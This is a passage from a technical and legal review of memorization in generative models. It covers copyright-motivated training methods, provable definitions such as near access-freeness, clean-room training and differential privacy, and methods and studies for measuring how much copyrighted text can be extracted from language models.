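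$$g_\perp = g_{\text{main}} - \lambda\,\frac{\langle g_{\text{main}}, g_{\text{feat}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{feat}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{feat}}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the resulting update is at right angles to the forbidden gradient. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz prove that such an update, if small enough, doesn't improve the model's fit to the forbidden caption. But $\lambda = 1$ made training unstable, so their experiments use 0.1, which removes only a tenth of the update's component along the forbidden gradient at each step. The proof doesn't cover that setting, and even at $\lambda = 1$ it covers only one small step at a time, because the forbidden direction changes as the weights do.

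The measured effect is still large. On 2,413 video frames, a score for how much the output looks like a copy of the training image fell from 0.62 to 0.22, while the outputs matched their captions about as well as before. In a harsher test, with a model trained on a single image, the score fell only from 0.73 to 0.67. The score measures image copying, so it doesn't show whether a viewer would still recognize the character.

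Kothandaraman and Pytlarz use a language model to divide each original caption into safe and "copyright-sensitive" parts, so that they don't have to write thousands of captions by hand. The language model can divide them badly. In one of their examples, the forbidden caption reasonably includes a purple character with a white hat, a blue scarf and a sword, but it also includes a wooden floor and a bookshelf full of books, which a judge would filter out as stock elements. The floor and bookshelf are in the main caption too, so the method pushes the model being trained both towards and away from them.

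### Training on rewritten text

A developer can also change the training text instead of the objective. The model that Lee and colleagues trained only on rewritten documents did best on their questions, but it also picked up some of the original wording. Its log-probability for phrases from the original documents rose about two thirds as much as it did for the model trained on repeated originals. Some of those phrases were probably technical terms that any accurate rewrite has to use, but the rewriting model may also have kept wording it could have changed.

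In *Project Alexandria*, Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues (2025) consider simple paraphrase legally doubtful and propose a more drastic conversion for scientific papers. A language model, instructed not to copy the original wording, turns each paragraph into a "Knowledge Unit", a structured record of the things mentioned, their attributes and how they relate. Language models that answered multiple-choice questions from these records did about 95% as well as models given the original text, across biology, physics, mathematics and computer science. The answering models had the records in their prompts and were not trained on them, so the figure shows how many facts survive the conversion, but not how many a model would learn from training on the records.

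The conversion doesn't remove all the wording either. In Schuhmann and colleagues' example, the source puts the Moon's closest distance to Earth "far beyond" a certain limit, and the record keeps those two words. Two ordinary words don't matter legally. Fiction is a bigger problem, because a record of the lighthouse scene would keep all of the detailed plot even without the author's sentences. Schuhmann and colleagues note that German law can protect complex narratives that come from an author's imagination.

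Schuhmann and colleagues defend the copying that rewriting requires by arguing that German law allows temporary copies for text mining, and that American courts have usually accepted text mining as fair use, citing the decisions on Google Books and the HathiTrust digital library. *Ross* is a less favorable precedent, because the reworded headnotes infringed even though the drafters had been told not to simply copy them. A rewriting model with a similar instruction could produce millions of such texts before training starts.

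These methods all label text using observable signals, such as surprise, repetition, a list of titles or a caption, rather than a court's test.

| Method | What it suppresses | Who or what labels it | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking chosen spans | The chosen words | People | Finding the spans | Hides any facts in the span; masked names may leave traces |
| Surprise Masking | Text that a public model finds unlikely | The public model and a threshold | Scoring all the data; a labelled sample to set the threshold | Hides new facts |
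| Memorization Sinks | Repeated documents | A duplicate finder | Neurons that the developer later discards | Part of the memorization remains; inconsistent IDs weaken it |
| Obliviate | Exact sequences from listed texts | Whoever compiles the list | Extra training for each text | Questions can still draw out the content |
| ParaPO | Passages the model recites | The model's own output | Paraphrasing and extra training | Can reward close paraphrase |
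| Gradient projection (images) | Features in a forbidden caption | A language model | A second gradient for every step | Forbids stock elements; the proof doesn't cover the setting used |
| Rewriting the data | The original wording | The rewriting model | Rewriting every document | Can carry over plot and some wording |

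## Definitions that promise a guarantee

Neither these methods nor the goldfish loss guarantees that a model won't reproduce a given work. The evidence for them is mostly experimental, and an experiment covers only the prompts that someone tried. Some computer scientists have instead tried to define non-copying mathematically, so that they can prove a model meets the definition. They start by comparing the trained model with one that never saw the work, as the doctrine of independent creation suggests.

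### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call their definition near access-freeness, after the "access" to a work that a copyright claimant has to show. For each copyrighted work $C$ in the training data, the developer names a safe model that trained without it. The real model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt $x$ and every possible output $y$,

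$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

If $k$ is 0, the two models must behave identically. Each extra bit of $k$ doubles the limit on how many times likelier an output can be than under the safe model. Summing the inequality over outputs gives the same limit for any set of outputs, including all those substantially similar to $C$. The chance of copying is therefore at most $2^k$ times the chance that the safe model produces something substantially similar by accident.

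Suppose a safe model gives a 50-token passage a probability of $e^{-75}$, as in the example of the deleted neurons. That is about $2^{-108}$.

| $k$ | Highest permitted chance of generating the passage |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 5 × 10⁻³³ |
| 50 bits | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 100 bits | 0.3% |
| 109 bits | no limit |

Training a safe model for every work would cost far too much. Vyas and colleagues split the data in half and train one model on each half, so if a work appears only once, one of the two never saw it. They then combine the models by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each output:

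$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the smaller probabilities, and dividing by it makes them add up to 1. The resulting $k$ is at most $\log_2(1/Z(x))$.

Suppose the lighthouse scene is in the first half of the data and a poem is in the second. For some prompt, the models might behave like this:

| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller | Combined model |
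|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse scene | 50% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Poem | practically 0 | 50% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Ordinary reply A | 30% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Ordinary reply B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Each model recites a protected text half the time, but the combined model almost never does. For each output, the combined model uses the smaller of the two models' probabilities. These add up to $Z(x) = 0.4$, so $k$ is $\log_2(1/0.4)$, or about 1.3 bits. The method relies on the two models assigning similar probabilities to ordinary text. If their probabilities overlap little, $Z(x)$ is small and $k$ is large.

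If a work appears in $m$ documents, the developer has to split the data into $m+1$ parts and train a model on each to be sure that at least one model is trained without the work. A bestseller with a thousand copies in the data would require 1,001 models, each trained on about a thousandth of the text.

Vyas and colleagues found that in language models with 350 million weights, the average $k$ for a single token was only 7% of the entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is. If every passage had that ratio, the chance of copying would shrink exponentially with the passage's length. But this is an average over random training text, and the two models' predictions differ most on memorized passages.

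They also trained an image generator on small photographs, with many extra copies of two of them. They rejected any output that the full model found more than $2^{500}$ times as likely as either model trained on half the data did. The filter rejected only 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images copied the two photographs. They estimate that an exact image takes about 7,680 bits to specify, so even with an allowance of 500 bits, the chance of producing an exact copy is below $2^{-7000}$. A safe model is far more likely to produce a recognizably similar picture by accident, but nobody knows how much more likely.

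### A budget for each answer

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to existing models. It pairs Llama 3.1 70B with a model of 1.8 billion weights that the team trained only on openly licensed and public-domain text. The method mixes the two models' probabilities for each token, staying as close to Llama as a budget allows. Unspent budget carries over to later tokens. If Llama seems to have memorized the prompt, the budget starts below zero, so the small model writes the opening of the answer.

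To measure copying, He and colleagues used excerpts from 16 novels still in copyright. They also checked the accuracy of generated biographies, because copyright does not protect facts under *Feist*. At settings that removed at least three quarters of the excess copying, 53% of the claims in the mixture's biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the small model alone. The mixture ran only about 10% slower than Llama.

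Their main guarantee limits the average divergence between the models, which is weaker than limiting the probability of every output. Suppose a model recites the 50-token passage a tenth of the time and otherwise matches the safe model. Its average divergence is only about 10 bits, even though it makes the passage $2^{105}$ times as likely as the safe model does. The program itself is stricter, because it also limits the divergence at each token. He and colleagues say that meeting the definition does not legally certify non-infringement, and that it means little unless the safe model's data is free of copyrighted text.

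### Recovering a work from its ideas

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can still reproduce its training data word for word. The proof takes two functions representing legal concepts as given. SubSim(*w*) is the set of all works substantially similar to a work *w*, and ideas(*w*) describes the parts of *w* that copyright does not protect.

A training method is tainted if a single fixed procedure can turn ideas(*w*) into a copy of something in the training data more than 99% of the time, for every dataset and every work *w* in it. Nobody could write all those works into the procedure beforehand, so the copied expression must come from the model.

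Cohen's simplest example is a program that stores each training text under its ideas and returns the text when a prompt matches them. Suppose the developer trains two such models on separate halves of the data and combines them as above. Given the ideas of the lighthouse scene, the first model returns the scene with probability 1. The second model was not trained on the scene and gives it a probability of, say, $2^{-108}$. The smaller of the two probabilities is $2^{-108}$ for the scene and 0 for everything else. The total is therefore also $2^{-108}$, and dividing by it gives the scene a probability of 1, so the combined model outputs the scene every time.

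The theorem about the two halves still holds, but $k$ for this prompt is 108 bits, so the bound allows any probability up to 1. A developer could require a small $k$ for every prompt, but Cohen shows that this fails too, because a user can repeat a prompt. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip. The trained model answers prompt number 1 with a slightly biased flip whose direction gives the first bit of the training data, prompt number 2 with one that gives the second bit, and so on. With $k = 0.1$, the correct bit can come up 53.6% of the time. The majority answer over 5,000 tries is then wrong about once in five million times, so the user can recover the whole dataset.

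No developer would build either model on purpose, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings. But Cohen also describes some evidence of a practical weakness, from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator protected in a similar way. Prompting with a picture's original caption produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time, and repeating the prompt and keeping the closest result raised this to 13.64%. The protection they tested differed somewhat from the published algorithm, so the test isn't conclusive.

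### The clean room

Cohen's own definition borrows from the clean-room method Altai used when it had programmers rewrite its code without seeing Computer Associates' version. It compares a user's behaviour with a model trained on all the data to the same user's behaviour in an imaginary clean room, where the model's training data lacks one copyrighted work and everything derived from it.

Let $\beta$ be a small probability. A user is $\beta$-blameless if, whichever work is missing from the clean room, they have at most a $\beta$ chance of producing something substantially similar to it there. The same limit applies to works that were never in the data. Training is $(\kappa,\beta)$-clean if every $\beta$-blameless user has at most a $\kappa$ chance of copying any copyrighted work in the real setting.

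The definition covers any number of prompts, and the user may know the ideas of a work or even its full text. Someone who pastes in a novel and asks for it back would also copy it in the clean room, so the definition doesn't protect them. The definition rules out tainted training if enough ideas can each be expressed in many ways, and those expressions differ so much that no single work resembles two of them. This condition fails where merger applies, because merger concerns ideas that can be worded in only a few ways.

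Courts generally hold people liable for infringement whether or not they meant to copy, so protecting blameless users is more a policy aim than a statement of current law. Some scholars want an exception for users of generative AI, citing a 1995 decision, *Netcom*, that required a deliberate act. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) cites the same decision to argue that extraction attacks show only part of what infringement requires.

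### Differential privacy

One known way to meet the clean-room definition is differential privacy, which statisticians and computer scientists developed to protect personal records. The aim is that nobody can tell much from the result whether any one record was in the data. For a training method $M$, any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one item, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

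Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give more privacy. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each item can change the weights and then adding random noise to the updates. The loss can stay the same. The guarantee holds whatever a user later does with the model, including prompting it repeatedly.

Cohen proves that such training is clean if the dataset is "golden", meaning that no copyrighted work is the source of more than one item in it. A golden dataset could include an album cover or a parody of it, but not both. If the data draws on $N$ copyrighted works, the chance of copying is at most

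$$\kappa = (e^{\varepsilon}N+1)\beta+N\delta$$

Cohen imagines Stephen King, who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk for his next novel, and Joe Schmoe, who accepts one in ten for a wedding toast. With $\varepsilon=5$ and $N=200{,}000$, Cohen says King needs a $\beta$ of about $10^{-15}$ and Schmoe about $10^{-6}$. The formula requires smaller values, about $3\times10^{-17}$ and $3\times10^{-9}$, even if $\delta$ is negligible. Cohen guesses that a careful user can reach $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-9}$, so the toast is borderline and the novel is out of reach. Cohen also considers a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items feasible but expensive, and calls one big enough for pretraining "hopeless".

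#### Why repeated copies defeat it

The definition compares datasets that differ by one item. If a work appears in $m$ items, removing it takes $m$ steps, and each step multiplies the permitted probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds another $\delta$. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ per sequence of 1,024 tokens for Google's billion-weight model of the same name, and counts repeated sequences as separate items. The table shows how quickly the permitted probability grows when the definition is applied once per copy to the 50-token passage from before.

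| Sequences containing the passage | Highest permitted chance of generating it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9 billion |
| 7 | 0.002% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 13 | no limit |

These are worst-case figures, and a finer calculation might lower them. But a famous passage appears on far more than 13 web pages. A novel's plot has the same problem even if the data contains only one copy of the book, because a 100,000-word novel fills well over a hundred sequences.

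In tests, VaultGemma memorized less than its guarantee allows. Sinha and colleagues tested about a million training samples, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and found no memorization, even when they allowed 10% of a suffix to differ. Every Gemma model without differential privacy had memorized some text.

#### The cost in facts

VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size that Google trained without differential privacy. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as useful overall as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

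Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, looked at facts more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of which didn't exist when the model was first trained. Then they asked the model to write those 124 articles and checked its claims against the originals.

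| Training | Claims that the original article supports |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% |
| Private, $\varepsilon=16$ | 33.8% |
| Private, $\varepsilon=8$ | 31.6% |

Private training removed most or all of the gain. The privately trained models also produced false details instead of just omitting the missing facts. In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues varied how often each fact appeared. A fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it, and under stricter settings the model didn't learn even the most frequent facts. The goldfish loss also puts rarely reported facts at risk, but differential privacy probably causes more of them to be lost because it limits learning from every token of a rare text.

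### Whether copyright reduces to privacy

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, argue that neither near access-freeness nor differential privacy fits the purpose of copyright. Privacy rules are meant to limit a record's influence, whereas copyright is meant to encourage later authors to draw on earlier works, as long as they don't take protected expression without permission. A definition that limits all influence will also restrict uses the law allows, such as drawing on old books, facts and ideas or writing parodies.

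These definitions can also miss real copying. Andy Warhol made a series of portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on Warhol's portraits could reproduce Goldsmith's original expression without being trained on her photograph. If the safe model for her photograph was also trained on the portraits, the two models could be identical and both could infringe.

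Elkin-Koren and colleagues explain why it is difficult to save near access-freeness by using safe models that have been trained on a work but have kept only its ideas. The trained model has to stay close to the safe models for all the works at once. Suppose the safe model for a news article has learned the reporter's scoop, but the safe model for an unrelated novel hasn't. The scoop is improbable under the novel's safe model, so it has to be improbable under the trained model too. Every safe model would therefore need to have learned the unprotected content of every work, and building such models would already require separating ideas from expression, which is the original problem.

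Vyas and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that copyright infringement takes more than a few bits. A seven-digit telephone number carries about 23 bits. At the rate in the earlier example, an *Infopaq*-sized extract of 16 tokens carries about 35 bits. A budget of 25 bits would let the model learn the number and keep its chance of producing the extract to about 0.1%. But 300 telephone numbers carry about 7,000 bits, and under *Feist* anyone may copy those too. The budget limits how much the model copies, whether or not copyright protects the material.

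Cohen calls the claim that copyright reduces to privacy a straw man and agrees with most of the criticism. Cohen replies that a guarantee only has to be sufficient. It may forbid too much, which leaves room for improvement, but it fails if it allows infringement. Golden data therefore excludes derived works as well as copies. In the Warhol example, the portraits derive from the photograph, so the clean room has to leave them out too. The developer then needs to know which works derive from which, and the text or image alone often doesn't show that.

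Cohen also concedes to Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that a defendant can't escape liability by showing that they would have copied the same work from somewhere else. A low $k$ therefore helps only by making outputs that copy a work rarer, and is no defence once such an output occurs.

*DCS* (2026) again describes infringement in terms of differential privacy. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, instead propose that an output infringes if the system could not have produced it without a particular work. They offer this as an addition to existing tests, and it gives different answers from substantial similarity. An imitation of Cormac McCarthy's style could infringe without copying a sentence if the system needed one particular book of his to produce it. An output stating a fact that only one article reports could presumably infringe too. A close copy could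 be lawful if the system could have produced it without the original. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing output to the training data enlarges the set of permitted outputs, because the system no longer depends on the original alone. An author's claim would therefore weaken as imitations spread into training data.

### What the definitions leave to the law

Cohen doesn't try to compute ideas(*w*) or SubSim(*w*). For the lighthouse scene, ideas(*w*) might contain only the theme that grief changes a person's sense of time. If a model given that theme produced a keeper who tells the date in gallons, the detail would have come from the model. But ideas(*w*) might also include the gallons, in which case the user would have supplied them. The mathematics works with either choice, and only the legal tests for ideas and expression can decide between them. Near access-freeness likewise doesn't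 specify which outputs count as substantially similar. Its theorems hold even if only the exact text counts, but they then give no guarantee about paraphrase.

Separating this input still lets a developer prove a bound before anyone settles the legal question. Suppose a model is near access-free with $k=10$, and a court later decides that the detailed plot of the lighthouse scene is protected. If the safe model would invent that plot once in a billion attempts, the trained model produces it at most about once in a million. The same calculation sets no useful limit on the theme, since a safe model might write about grief and time in one story out of ten. This is the right result because anyone may use the theme. The comparison with a safe model therefore separates common ideas from unusual expression without a list of either, but it treats an unusual idea or a new fact like unusual expression.

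The definition of tainted training also suggests an experiment in which researchers give a model only a description of a work's unprotected elements and see how much of the author's expression the model reproduces. The researchers have to write that description, so their legal judgment about what is unprotected is in a document that others can read and dispute.

Some decisions don't require that judgment. Cohen proposes that when a user's output infringes, the model's provider should pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could count how often it appeared.

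## Measuring how much training text can be extracted

No practical training method guarantees that a model won't reproduce a famous novel, so someone has to test the finished model. A badly designed test can miss that a model has memorized most of a book, or falsely indicate that it copied a text it never trained on.

### One answer or many samples

The standard test, an exact match on 50 tokens under greedy decoding, takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But chatbots usually pick at random among the likely tokens, so users may see passages that the test misses and may never see some that it finds.

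The alternative is to compute the probability of the exact suffix. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, do this without generating any text. They run the model once over the real passage and multiply the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens. If the result is $p$, the chance that the exact suffix appears at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

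$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table applies this formula to three invented passages.

| Probability of the correct token | Greedy decoding | One sample | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% at 49 positions; 45% at one, where a wrong token has 50% | Never | 43% | Practically certain |
| 90% at every position | Always | 0.5% | 40% |
| 60% at every position | Always | 1 in 124 billion | Practically 0 |

More than two in five samples reproduce the first passage, but the standard test would miss it. A user would need about 580 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the second passage at least once. The standard test would count the third passage as memorized, although nobody who samples from the model will ever see it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose greedy decoding, so an evaluator of such a model needs results from both greedy decoding and sampling.

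Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if $p$ is at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. To reach that, the model has to give the correct tokens a probability of about 87% on average.

### Allowing for small differences

An exact match fails if the model writes "Mom" where the book has "Mum". Edit distance allows for such differences by counting the fewest token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. A typical limit is five edits in a 50-token suffix.

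*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (March 2026) presents a method for estimating the total probability of all suffixes within a set edit distance of the original text. In an example from *The Great Gatsby*, the most likely continuation from Llama 1 13B differs slightly from the book and has a probability of 14.8%. The exact text has a probability of 14.3%, and another slightly altered version has 6.7%. The standard test does not count this passage as extracted, yet at least 35.8% of samples would be near-verbatim copies.

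With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with at most two replaced tokens, too many to add up all their probabilities. Sampling is possible but slow, because a reliable estimate of a 0.1% probability takes about 100,000 samples for each passage. The March 2026 method instead uses beam search to collect the most likely continuations, then adds up the probabilities of those within the limit. This takes about as much computation as 20 samples. The result is a lower bound, since it leaves out any near-copies that the search didn't find.

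With the method, researchers could extract 2.57% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B, up from 1.42%. Some passages in the experiments had zero probability of being extracted exactly but a probability above 85% of being extracted near-verbatim. This matters for the goldfish loss because a model might get a masked token wrong and then return to the author's text, and an exact-match test would not count that as copying.

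### Comparing with unseen text

The probability that a model will reproduce a training passage means little unless it is compared with the probability for unseen text, as Cooper and colleagues propose in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. When they pasted Wikipedia passages into the prompt and asked a version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat them, it repeated 70.1% of the training passages exactly and 70.6% of the unseen ones. Without the unseen passages, this result could be mistaken for evidence that the model had memorized 70% of its training data.

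For a rigorous test, the researchers took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predate the model's December 2023 training cutoff, and 5,000 unseen passages from entries dated 2024. They measured the probability that the model gave to each passage's real suffix, and used the fifth-highest probability among the unseen passages as a threshold. Another unseen passage of the same kind has at most about a 0.1% chance (5 in 5,001) of scoring higher. They claim memorization only for training passages that score above the threshold.

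| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Rate expected for unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed for a memorization claim | 95% | 0.00089% |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus expected false alarms | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The short suffixes seem to show ten times as much memorization in the first row, but the last row reverses the order. A good predictor can often predict the next ten tokens with near certainty, so even a very high probability is weak evidence of memorization. It almost never gets 50 tokens right by prediction alone, so a probability of one in 112,000 is already reason to suspect memorization.

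The threshold's accuracy depends on the unseen texts. If they are harder to predict than the training texts, the threshold will be too low and the evaluator will claim too much extraction. The threshold will be too high if the unseen texts contain older material that the model trained on. One novel that the researchers used as a control, Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had surely trained on, so they removed the quotations. Some works have no close unseen match. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the existing ones.

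A threshold like this protects a developer against false accusations, but a passage that scores below it may still be in the weights. A developer who claims that a model doesn't reproduce its training text needs a different argument. The best available one is a comparison with a control model that never saw the passages, which Hans and colleagues used to test the goldfish loss.

If an evaluator tests $n$ randomly chosen passages and the model recites none, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding no recitations in 2,000 passages therefore means there could still be as many as about 150 in a collection of 100,000. The result also covers only the kinds of prompts the evaluator tried.

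### Completing text that researchers had deleted

Some evidence seems to undermine all of these tests. Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected the 50-token passages that each model could complete from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

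Some models recite passages that were deleted from their training data, so reciting a passage may not prove that a model memorized it. Cooper and colleagues reply that these models did train on the passages, because the deletion left near-duplicates in the data. They count any text within a small edit distance of a passage as a copy of it.

Liu and colleagues' results mostly support this reply. They searched the data for a few randomly chosen passages that the new models could still complete, and found near-duplicates of every one. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a memorized passage, the models could still complete only about 1% of the passages. Many of these were patterns that a model can continue without having memorized them, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a similar search of OLMo 2 1B's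 training data, which found many memorized software licences and other boilerplate. These texts exist in many slightly different versions.

The two groups disagree mainly about what follows from the facts, and both of their conclusions can be right. Liu and colleagues conclude that overlapping runs of tokens are a poor way to decide whether a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues conclude that recitation is still good evidence if the texts treated as unseen really are unseen.

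The near-duplicate reply doesn't cover a second experiment. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of a passage, about 250 tokens long, that was too recent for the original training data. In one setting, they replaced about half the tokens in each version with random ones, and even a model with half a billion weights learned to reproduce the undamaged passage. These versions were far outside a limit of five edits in 50, so none would count as a near-duplicate, yet the model plainly learned the passage from them. The set-up was artificial, but it shows that no fixed edit distance can determine whether a model has learned from a text.

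### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Most memorization research reports averages over random passages, but courts consider particular works. Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study therefore measured how much of 200 individual books could be extracted from 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. The researchers picked half of the books at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta.

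The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability of the second half of each window (the suffix) given the first. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The table compares the first *Harry Potter* novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the Meta case.

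| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on Books3. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter* and of George Orwell's *1984*. Its average over random Books3 passages was only about 0.6%. A developer could truthfully quote that average in answer to J. K. Rowling, even though it doesn't measure how much of her book the model memorized.

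Size explains only part of the difference between models. Llama 3.1 70B had 49.1% coverage of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models typically memorized more than older ones of similar size. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen haven't said whether they used Books3, so the gap could come from the data, the training, or both.

Coverage also depends on prompt length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Longer prompts could in principle make any text easier to predict, so the researchers ran the same test on a novel published in 2025, after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, they extracted nothing from it at any prompt length.

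Each window used to measure coverage starts with 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage doesn't mean that a model can reproduce the book on its own. To test this, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It produced nearly the whole novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, which they call an extreme case. Whether weights that can do this are themselves a copy is a separate legal question.

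#### Memorized text that nobody could extract

In the 2026 paper on first principles, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B again on four of these books, matching each with a later book by the same author. They set the threshold for each book at the highest probability that the model gave to any suffix in the later book, after removing quotations from older works. These thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, far below the 0.1% they had used before. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost none of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*.

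But getting a 95% chance of seeing a passage that the model produces with probability $10^{-21}$ would take about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore now call a passage *extractably* memorized only if it also appears within a realistic number of attempts. With a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* drops from 68.5% to 12.3%, or to 18.7% if up to five edits are allowed. Both the 68.5% and 12.3% figures are correct, but an author's lawyer will prefer the higher one and the developer's lawyer the lower.

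### Planting texts at random

The book results don't show why Llama memorized *Harry Potter* and not *Sandman Slim*. Popular books have more copies online, and people discuss and quote them more. To separate such causes, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights and planted texts in the training data. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed documents that already matched it. Any systematic difference between the groups must then come from the number of copies.

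The table gives their results for passages from little-read Project Gutenberg books, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The score is the chance that a planted passage has a lower loss than one not in the training data, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies planted | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

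Wei and colleagues also found that the same number of copies had less effect in a larger dataset. Five copies of a text led to more memorization in a dataset of 100 billion tokens than in one of 500 billion. When they planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model hadn't memorized them, but when they planted texts only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they spread the copies evenly. A developer who tests for memorization with passages planted early will therefore underestimate it.

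One of their tests separates wording from content. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, added one sentence from each pair to the training text at random, and checked which one the trained model assigned a higher probability. Because only the wording differs, a preference for the added sentence shows that the model has learned its wording. Choosing the sentence at random rules out the explanation that it was just better English.

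The choice of measure affected the results again. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss showed a clear effect starting at four copies, but an exact-match test showed none until 16. A developer who ran only the exact-match test could conclude that four copies have no effect.

The smaller model memorized popular and little-read books about equally well, and the larger model memorized popular ones only slightly better. This suggests that Llama memorized *Harry Potter* mainly because its training data contained many copies of the book, and that discussion of the book mattered less. But Wei and colleagues planted only short passages, and discussion might matter more in larger models.

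### Counting five-word matches

Outside researchers usually can't compute these probabilities for commercial models, so they have to compare the generated text with the book. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) used this approach and found that some deployed commercial models can also reproduce large amounts of copyrighted books. The researchers counted a matching span toward a book's total only if it was long enough to be evidence of memorization by itself.

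*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another 2026 paper on commercial models, uses a much looser rule and reports coverage of up to 85–90% for some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure isn't valid evidence. The researchers behind *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* generated about a hundred times as much text as each book contains. They counted a word of the book as covered if it belonged to any five-word run that also appeared anywhere in the output. In the lighthouse story, an output containing the phrase "the inspector came in March" would cover five words, and any model writing about an inspector might produce it.

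Studies in this field usually count only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports 243 results, one for each combination of book and model. In 24 of them, coverage was 20% to 51%, even though no output matched its corresponding excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. The prompts also described the excerpt's content, sometimes in the book's own words. The researchers excluded five-word phrases that appeared in the prompt, but a model could still assemble a matching phrase from separate words in the prompt.

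A test on books published after the models' training would show how many of the matches come from prediction, but the paper doesn't include one. In one of its controls, GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, and no output matched the book for more than 18 words in a row. The paper describes the control results as "near-zero extraction", but Cooper points out that 19.4% can't be close to zero in a control and also mean, in the main experiment, that a model has memorized a fifth of a book.

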